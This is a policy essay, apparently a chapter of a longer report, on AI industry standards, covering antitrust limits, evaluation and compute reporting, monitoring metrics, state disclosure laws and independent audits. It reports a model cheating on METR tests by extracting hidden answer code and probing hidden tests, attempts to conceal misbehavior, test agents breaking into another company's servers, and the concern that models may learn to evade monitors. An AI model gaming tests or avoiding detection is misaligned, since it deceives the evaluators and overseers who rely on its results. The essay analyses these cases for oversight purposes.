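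An agreement among competitors can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense, because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

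Standards bodies have more freedom, but they can get into trouble if one side captures them, as happened in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel pipe for this purpose, and other steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote no. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

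Indian Head, which made the plastic pipe, sued and won $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law tripled to $11.4 million. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which is legal, and the jury found that it had not broken the association's rules. The Supreme Court still upheld the verdict, because companies with a financial interest had used their votes to decide a private standard that kept a competitor's product out of the market. The Court accepted that industry standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgment and the procedures stop members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

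AI developers could easily end up in a similar dispute. Suppose companies that keep their models on their own servers controlled a standards body and required every developer to be able to switch off a dangerous model remotely. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, could not comply. The requirement might be a sensible response to a real danger, but the body would have to show that it had considered the evidence fairly and had not adopted the requirement just to put a rival out of business.

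Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. If a body notifies the antitrust authorities of its work, courts must apply the rule of reason and cannot award more than actual damages. To qualify, it needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The act protects only the body itself, so in a case like Indian Head's, a qualifying body would owe at most $3.8 million, but the steel companies that packed the vote would still owe $11.4 million.

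Uncertainty about antitrust law may also deter projects that are probably legal. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can stop laboratories from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. The authorities withdrew their general guidelines on such collaborations in December 2024 without replacing them. A company can ask for an official opinion in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months, which is too long if a dangerous flaw needs an immediate joint response.

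### From sharing a test to delaying training

Sharing a test method is among the safest agreements AI developers might make. If Google gives the other Forum members a new way to measure whether a model can break into a power company's network, each member still decides what to build and when to release it. The exchange becomes riskier if it reveals more than the test. An article in Lawfare warns of greater uncertainty when companies need access to each other's unreleased models and confidential safety research.

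An agreement on a release threshold carries more risk because it restricts what developers can sell. Six developers might agree, for example, that none of them will release a model that passes the power company test until it has certain safeguards. They would have a reasonable case if the threshold addressed a specific danger, rested on good evidence and left each company free to do more. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recalls that European carmakers gave up that freedom when they cooperated on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required, and that they had to pay about $1 billion in fines.

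An agreement to delay training carries the most legal risk of the three, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output and refuse to consider the safety benefits. Lawyers disagree about this. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers made their position worse by talking about slowing down, instead of stressing joint safety procedures and treating any delay as a side effect. The risk also depends on how firmly developers commit to each other, since a company that decides for itself to pause has made no agreement, as another article in Lawfare points out.

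In September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google after the companies' leaders publicly supported slower development on the same day. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the customers claim the four companies made an illegal agreement, but do not object to each company slowing down on its own. The customers will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public statements of support are weak evidence of one.

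Some supporters of joint limits have suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect competitors that cooperate for national defense. The president starts the process, and the attorney general must then find that the agreement is necessary and that nothing less restrictive would reasonably work. Companies have a defense against antitrust claims if they follow the approved terms and do not deliberately break the law. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has authorized such agreements for munitions and nuclear energy, though no published court decision has tested how far the protection goes.

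This could cover a release threshold or even a delay in training, but only if the president wanted it. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Critics have accused the leading labs of forming a cartel. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says developers need not wait for an exemption to begin the work (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). He is right about shared tests and common reports, which O'Reilly wanted to start with.

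### How much of O'Reilly's plan the Forum has carried out

The Forum has made more progress on sharing best practices than on any other step O'Reilly proposed. Its members exchange warnings they would once have kept to themselves, and its reports give outsiders a fair idea of what careful developers do. But it concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its publications contain few of the everyday operating metrics O'Reilly also wanted.

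Members have only begun to agree on measurement. The jailbreak scale could let a customer or an official compare flaws in different companies' models, which was much harder before. Members have made less progress on reporting, because none of them has to publish its ratings or say how long it took to fix a severe jailbreak.

The Forum's mandate is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. It does not yet set standards itself, and it has no power over a member that ignores its advice. It would also struggle to qualify for the protection of the 2004 act, since it admits only frontier developers and gives nobody else a seat on its board. Opening its decisions to smaller developers, customers and independent experts would make its standards more credible and easier to defend in court, but the six members would have to accept that outsiders could sometimes outvote them.

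## Agreeing on what to measure and report about an AI system

A standards body for AI would have to decide how developers calculate the figures they report. Many of these figures depend on conventions, much as a company's profit does. In the tax credit dispute, two companies that bought the same machine could report first-year profits 12% apart. Two evaluators who test the same AI model can get results that differ by much more, even if neither makes a mistake.

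### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures the "time horizon" of AI models on software tasks. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on tasks of different lengths, and calculates the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same test software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work.

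METR's standard method is to count such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR discarded the attempts instead, the estimate rose to 71 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, more than 20 times the first figure.

For example, suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails the other six. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model succeeded on 8 of 20 tasks, or 40%. If the evaluator discards the six cheating attempts, it succeeded on 8 of 14, or 57%. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, it succeeded on 14 of 20, or 70%. The model's time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first convention and above it under the other two.

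Marking the attempts as failures makes sense because the model did not do the work, but it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing whether it would have, but in Sol's case this left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about such a capable model. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes is the hardest choice to defend, though an official who worries about break-ins may care a great deal that a model can get around the rules.

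METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Even the standard one had an interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR relied partly on other test scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It published all three figures and explained why they differed. But a developer could publish only the first to look cautious, or only the last to impress customers, and defend its choice by describing the method in a footnote, as companies did with the tax credit.

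### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

The test setup can matter as much as the scoring. A model needs software, called a harness, to give it the task, carry out its actions and determine what information it can keep from one step to the next.

ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs a test called ARC-AGI-3, in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who played the same games. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

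The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best Standard result, which used maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

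The Standard harness lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize has decided to report both scores from now on and to label each one.

OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI changed these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

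OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but its argument matters even more for safety tests, where a low score is reassuring. If a model does badly on a hacking test because the harness makes it forget what it has learned about the target, an attacker with a better harness will not have that problem. A reporting standard could require developers to run their safety tests with a harness at least as capable as the one they used to get the scores they advertise.

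Harness labels help only if people repeat them along with the scores. The press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

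### Counting training compute

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or compute. Developers measure compute in operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Whether the law covers a model can therefore depend on which operations the developer counts.

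Suppose a developer uses 3×10^25 operations to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another AI model), then 8×10^25 operations for its final training run. The final run alone is 20% below California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the two together come to 1.1×10^26, which is 10% above it.

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It doesn't mention compute used to generate training data, so a developer could argue that this compute doesn't count and that its model falls outside the law.

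The European Commission (2025) addresses this question in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for its strictest duties. A developer must count the operations it used to generate synthetic data, including data it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it generated 100 samples and trained the model on the best ten, it must count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. In the example, counting only a tenth of the synthetic data would add 0.3×10^25 operations, bringing the total to 8.3×10^25, below California's threshold again.

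The Commission lets developers leave evaluations and red teaming out of their compute count. This is sensible, since a developer should not come under stricter rules because it tested its model more thoroughly. The exclusion for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, is more questionable. The developer does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model, although the smaller one may gain many of its abilities. The research group Epoch AI lists distillation and synthetic data among the methods that regulations often leave out, even though these methods can use a lot of compute and make models more capable.

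The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on training compute recommends not counting compute spent on versions of a model that the developer abandons, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Commission similarly excludes failed experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learned. Both exclusions are reasonable in principle, since the threshold is a rough guide to what the finished model can do, but outsiders cannot easily tell an abandoned experiment from a necessary step. Denain and Wu point out that the final training run comes after long and expensive exploration. A developer close to the threshold would have good reason to call as much of that exploration as possible abandoned work.

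The two bodies also differ on precision. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 8×10^25 operations may have used 1.04×10^26. The Forum would allow simplifications that change the total by less than 5%. This limit is much stricter, but it applies only to the calculation. The Forum's recommendations do not mention synthetic data, so they leave open whether to include it.

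The Forum would also let a developer with several versions of a model above the threshold report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer's own judgment is one way to choose that version. This saves work, but the best version overall may not be the most dangerous. For example, a slightly weaker version with extra training in virology could be a greater concern.

Even a perfect count of compute would be only a rough guide to risk. The Forum would prefer thresholds based on what models can do, and regards compute as a substitute until better measures are ready.

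### What a reporting standard has to settle

The same kinds of choices arise with the everyday controls that O'Reilly wanted companies to report, such as monitoring. AI agents can work on a developer's own computers for hours with little supervision. The developer can run a monitor, which may be another AI model, to check the agents' actions for signs of trouble. The share of agent activity that the developer monitors would be a useful figure to report, but a standard would have to settle seven things before anyone could compare it across companies.

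| What to settle | Question | Possible rule for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What does the figure count? | Individual actions, such as running a command or opening a web page |
| Boundary | Which activity does it cover? | All agents the company runs, including those in training and tests |
| Method | How does the company calculate it? | An action counts only if a monitor checked it within an hour |
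| Uncertainty | How far off could it be? | The company plants fake violations and reports how many the monitor caught, with a margin of error |
| Frequency | When does the company report? | Every quarter, and after any major change to the monitor |
| Correction | What happens after an error? | The company publishes the old and new figures and explains the difference |
| Access | Who sees what? | The public sees the totals, while auditors also see the logs and the gaps in coverage |

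A developer could get most of this from its own telemetry. If it logged every action an agent takes and every check by the monitor, it could calculate the share of actions that were checked. OpenAI probably collects much of the necessary data already, since METR attributes some of its confidence in the company to "extensive monitoring of internal deployments", which brought relevant incidents to light.

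The choice of unit can greatly change the result. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions in a day. Agents take 20 actions in each of 950 short sessions, or 19,000 in total. In each of the other 50, they work for hours and take 400 actions, or 20,000 in total. If the company monitors all of the short sessions but none of the long ones, it can truthfully report that it monitors 95% of sessions. But it monitors only 49% of actions, and it misses the sessions in which an agent has the most time to cause trouble.

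Which agents a figure covers matters just as much. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested, so a figure that covered only agents working for customers would have left them out.

Coverage also doesn't show how well the monitor works, since a company could reach 100% with one that misses nearly every violation. The table therefore includes planted violations. If the company plants 200 and the monitor catches 150, the detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the monitor covers 49% of actions and violations are spread evenly across the agents' work, the company would catch a little over a third of them.

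The rate of misbehavior can mislead without the other two figures, even though it is probably the one many people would rather know. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior, because more serious problems would probably come to light too. It also warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. A fall from 40 incidents to 10 is good news if coverage and detection rates have held steady, but it could be bad news if they have dropped.

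The list of unmonitored activities should stay private, because it would be very useful to an attacker.

### OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations

OpenAI has made its own proposals for what evaluators should disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended that outside evaluators report six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

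- the claim they are testing
- the content of the tests
- the system they tested, including its harness and safeguards
- the budget, such as the number of attempts and the cost
- the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities
- the checks they made for cheating and other distortions

The first item would have prevented much of the confusion over Astra. OpenAI distinguishes tests of what a model can do at its best from tests that compare models under equal conditions. An evaluator who states which kind a test is will find it harder to present its score as if it came from the other kind.

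The budget matters because models often do better with more attempts or more time. When the UK government's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as the result for that budget rather than as the limit of the model's ability.

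OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, at $200 per attempt. An attacker could expect one success for every $4,000 spent, which many criminal groups could afford, so the low success rate alone can understate the risk.

OpenAI cites METR's work on the earlier GPT-5.4 as an example of checking for distortions. The model's estimated time horizon was roughly 13 hours at first, but fell to about six after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which results they disqualified, why, and how much the estimate depends on those decisions.

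The guidance covers the method and boundary of a test very well, but it covers the other items in the table less fully. It praises METR for retesting models after changing its set of tasks, but it doesn't set a schedule for repeating tests or a procedure for correcting published errors. It also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, as opposed to its abilities.

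It also doesn't ask specifically for margins of error, which evaluators often get wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, has warned of this in its *New Report*, which presents statistical methods for evaluations. For example, a model that passes 30 of 50 tasks scores 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a rival that scores 70% on the same test might not really be better.

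OpenAI wrote the guidance for outside evaluators, but readers of a developer's own system card need the same information. OpenAI and its competitors would make a stronger commitment by agreeing to publish all six items for every safety test they run themselves.

### What state laws require developers to disclose

SB 53 requires developers to disclose a lot, but mostly in their own words. A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how the developer sets and assesses danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from models it uses only internally. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

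Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. All of this can go in a system card. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to follow industry best practices for these disclosures.

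Suppose two large developers test whether their models can help someone make a biological weapon. One asks its model 50 questions and accepts every refusal. The other lets experts spend weeks trying to get around the safeguards. Both can summarize the result as "no significant risk found", and California's law does not require either to report its test harness, budget or margin of error. The legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the sections that follow standardize little. An analysis for the State Assembly described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

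The law is more precise about incidents. Reports of a critical safety incident must include the date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers have 15 days to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

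But the definition is narrow. An incident usually qualifies only if it causes death or injury, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls also qualifies, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A model's break-in to another company's servers might therefore not count if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

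Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer informs the office of another reasonable schedule. The summaries would be a natural place to report how much agent activity the developer monitors, though the law does not require that figure.

Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This rule gives the state some protection against outright lies, but a developer may be able to choose its tests selectively without breaking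 it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows the California law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, but like the California law it lets them decide which tests to run and how to score them.

### Whether the science is ready

The most serious objection to a detailed standard is that nobody yet knows how to measure the risks of AI models well. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Leading models soon all score near the top of a given test, evaluators don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate can go out of date because models keep changing. Two of the three have worked on these problems in government, Vinh Nguyen as the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and Elham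 Tabassi as NIST's chief AI adviser.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, which gives advice on tests that a computer can mark automatically. For example, evaluators should always score different models in the same way, but may need to vary their prompts to get the best out of each one. If they adjust a test as they go, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

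But the network's guidance leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break through safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and the interpretation of results. These are among the hardest parts of assessing a frontier model. METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 both test agents, so the guidance covers neither.

A standards body that fixed a pass mark now could do harm. If it had required special safeguards in June 2026 for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether Sol needed them would have depended on how METR scored cheating. Developers would also have trained and tested their models to satisfy a measure that might be obsolete within a year.

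However, Nguyen and colleagues think the body should not wait. They would have it first certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a model's score on a particular day, and say openly that early evaluations are provisional. Even without agreement on how dangerous a model is, an auditor could check that a developer runs its promised tests before every release, keeps complete logs and responds to serious alerts within a day.

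The European Union has taken a similar risk with its own law, which applies duties to developers before there is a common evaluation method. The Commission expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first and plans to take this into account in enforcement. Its AI Office can work toward a common method if necessary.

Certifying a company's processes does not guarantee good results, as Responsible Care showed. A developer could run every required test, file every report and still release a dangerous model if the tests were too easy.

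Certification would be more useful if developers also had to publish figures, even imperfect ones like those in the company filings of 1935. An AI standard could start by standardizing how developers describe their tests, and could require them to show how the result changes under the main alternatives, as METR did for Sol. The body would still need to choose one version as the headline figure, because otherwise each developer would lead with its most favorable number.

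Some measures are also ready sooner than others. Counting how many of an agent's actions a monitor checked mostly requires keeping good logs, and planting violations to test the monitor is not much harder. A standards body could require both measures within months. Estimating whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon is much harder, so the body should probably require a full account of the test long before it sets a limit.

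## Independent audit and who sets its rules

A developer could adopt a good reporting standard and still publish false figures, so someone outside the company has to check them. These auditors need rules too. If a standard requires developers to report the share of agent actions they monitor, an auditor needs to know how many logs to sample and what to do if some are missing. Somebody then has to inspect the auditor's work, because an auditor can sign a report without having opened the logs.

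American finance splits the three jobs among several bodies. FASB writes the reporting rules. For listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the audit rules and inspects the auditors. For most private companies, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the audit rules and runs a program in which audit firms review each other. Until 2002, the accounting profession policed the audits of listed companies in much the same way.

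### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had hidden losses and debts in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms in the world, had approved the accounts.

Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 its partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose it, but the Houston partners who ran the audit had far more at stake.

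To catch bad audits, each large accounting firm hired another every three years to review its work. A firm that judged a competitor harshly could expect the same treatment when its own turn came. A Public Oversight Board, which the profession funded, supervised the reviews. In 2000 the profession's representatives refused to pay for a special review of auditors' independence that the SEC had asked the board to carry out. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its latest review, by Deloitte, had found its quality controls sound.

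Andersen's staff had meanwhile shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, long after Andersen had stopped auditing. Another of its clients, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act a month later.

The act ended self-regulation for auditors of listed companies. These auditors must now register with the PCAOB, which can fine them or bar them from this work. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, and only two may be accountants. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, as they do for FASB. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

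### Whether inspections improved audits

Some foreign governments, including China's, long refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, using foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

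*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Inspections began to affect different companies' audits at different times, so the paper could separate the effect of inspections from that of other reforms. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

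Many audits are still poor. PCAOB inspectors concluded that the auditor had gathered too little evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The typical audit is probably better than this, because inspectors look for risky ones. An auditor with too little evidence may also still reach the right answer. But these failure rates are high for a system two decades old.

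Auditors have also tried to cheat on inspections of their own work. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used their contacts to obtain confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine. Its staff then went back to some of those audits to improve the paperwork. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. An inspector of AI auditors could avoid this problem by examining every audit, which is feasible because there are only a handful of large developers.

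### When the audited company pays

The reforms of 2002 did not remove one source of the trouble, which is that companies pay their own auditors. Credit ratings show how this arrangement can fail badly. Investors used to pay agencies to rate bonds, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and needed top ratings to sell them to cautious investors. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another agency.

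The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The fees don't fully explain these ratings, because the agencies also relied on poor models of the housing market. But an agency that fixed its models would have had to give lower ratings and would have lost customers to its rivals.

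An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013) changed the arrangement for some of 473 plants by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecking some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

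AI evaluators depend on fewer clients than accountants do. An evaluator with five clients of equal size could lose a fifth of its income by offending one. Many evaluators are non-profits, which may not charge the developer, but they still need its permission to see unreleased models and could lose that access after a harsh report. The Gujarat remedy would work for AI only if developers also could not choose their evaluators or deny them access.

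### What a frontier AI audit would cover

The most detailed plan for auditing AI developers is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before launching AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Under the plan, auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true. They would also compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices. The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

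- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behavior by the AI system
- theft of models or user data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. A model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and a test of the finished product will not reveal that managers ignored a warning. Auditors would therefore need access to the inner workings of models, training records, information on how computing power is allocated, minutes of decisions, and staff. To protect trade secrets, a developer could let only a few auditors read the most sensitive files, and only on its premises.

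The plan grades audits by how much trust they deserve, on four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can vouch mainly for a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the developer, including doctored logs. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

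Each audit report would also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and would expire if the developer changed the system enough that those conditions were no longer met. An AI audit may be out of date within days, unlike a company's annual accounts, which describe a year that is over.

Too few people have the skills to audit AI developers, developers have little reason to submit to audits, and audits could turn into box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and that they decide which AI risks insurers may exclude from their policies. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of its standards. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from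 a developer. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but do not choose one in their main recommendations.

Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that could do these audits, so they have an interest in creating demand for them. The plan's case for giving auditors access is still persuasive, because outsiders cannot confirm claims about internal monitoring from public documents. The plan is weaker on what counts as good enough, because "industry best practices" are a poor standard while developers disagree about what they are.

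### The case for an audit standards board

Manheim, Martin and colleagues took up that problem in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They consider audits a promising way to find and manage the risks of AI, and say an audit must examine how a company develops a system as well as the finished product. But they argue that AI changes so fast that any fixed audit standard will soon be out of date. Publishing more standards can even do harm, they say, because companies faced with many inconsistent documents can ignore them or pick the easiest. They also argue that standards the industry writes for itself lack credibility. They conclude that AI needs a permanent board to write audit standards and keep revising them, with a say for people outside the industry, and they point to similar institutions in finance, aviation and nuclear energy.

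Most of these premises are sound. Evaluators have already had to change how they score cheating and what their harnesses store, so an audit manual from 2024 would be of little use now. But the need for revision does not prove that one board should do all the revising. A board can also be slow, as the Accounting Principles Board was with the tax credit.

The claim about credibility is too broad. When the PCAOB opened, it adopted the profession's existing audit standards as its own interim rules and kept many of them for years. It could hardly have done so if they had been worthless. Banks still rely on audits done under rules the accountants wrote when they lend to private companies. A regulator and an insurer also came to respect INPO's inspection standards, although the nuclear operators helped to write them.

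The failures at Andersen and in Responsible Care had more to do with enforcement. Andersen's reviewers were its competitors, and the chemical industry's outside auditors did not hold companies to any level of emissions. An industry can apparently write credible audit rules if an independent body inspects the auditors and can punish them. In accounting, the rules came from the auditors, who risked their own reputations and faced lawsuits when an audit failed. AI has few professional auditors, so an industry-led body would probably let the developers write the rules for their own audits, and in that case the skepticism of Manheim and colleagues seems justified.

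### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for a national AI registry, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would instead have several private regulators compete. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They would have government set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company the law covers would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

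Suppose the government decides that AI systems giving medical advice may produce no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000. One private regulator might require doctors to review a sample of answers, while another might develop software that blocks the dangerous ones. Companies would favor whichever method cost them less. The government would test the answers itself and revoke the license of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

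One danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as banks chose lenient rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the results. That could work for medical advice, where there are millions of answers to sample, but not for rare disasters. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe from each of five developers, but a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. If all five used the lax regulator, a catastrophe would occur about once in 20 years, and for most of that time the regulator's record would look as clean as a strict one's.

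### What California enacted

California considered something close to a regulatory market and then passed a much weaker version. Under early drafts of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose certified model hurt someone would have had a defense in court, giving developers a strong reason to seek certification. A later draft created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

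The version that became law in September 2026 contains neither the legal defense nor the commission. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant proposes its own tests and measures, and the agency can suspend or end a designation, for example over a conflict of interest. No developer has to hire one of these organizations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. If a developer does hire one and someone later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

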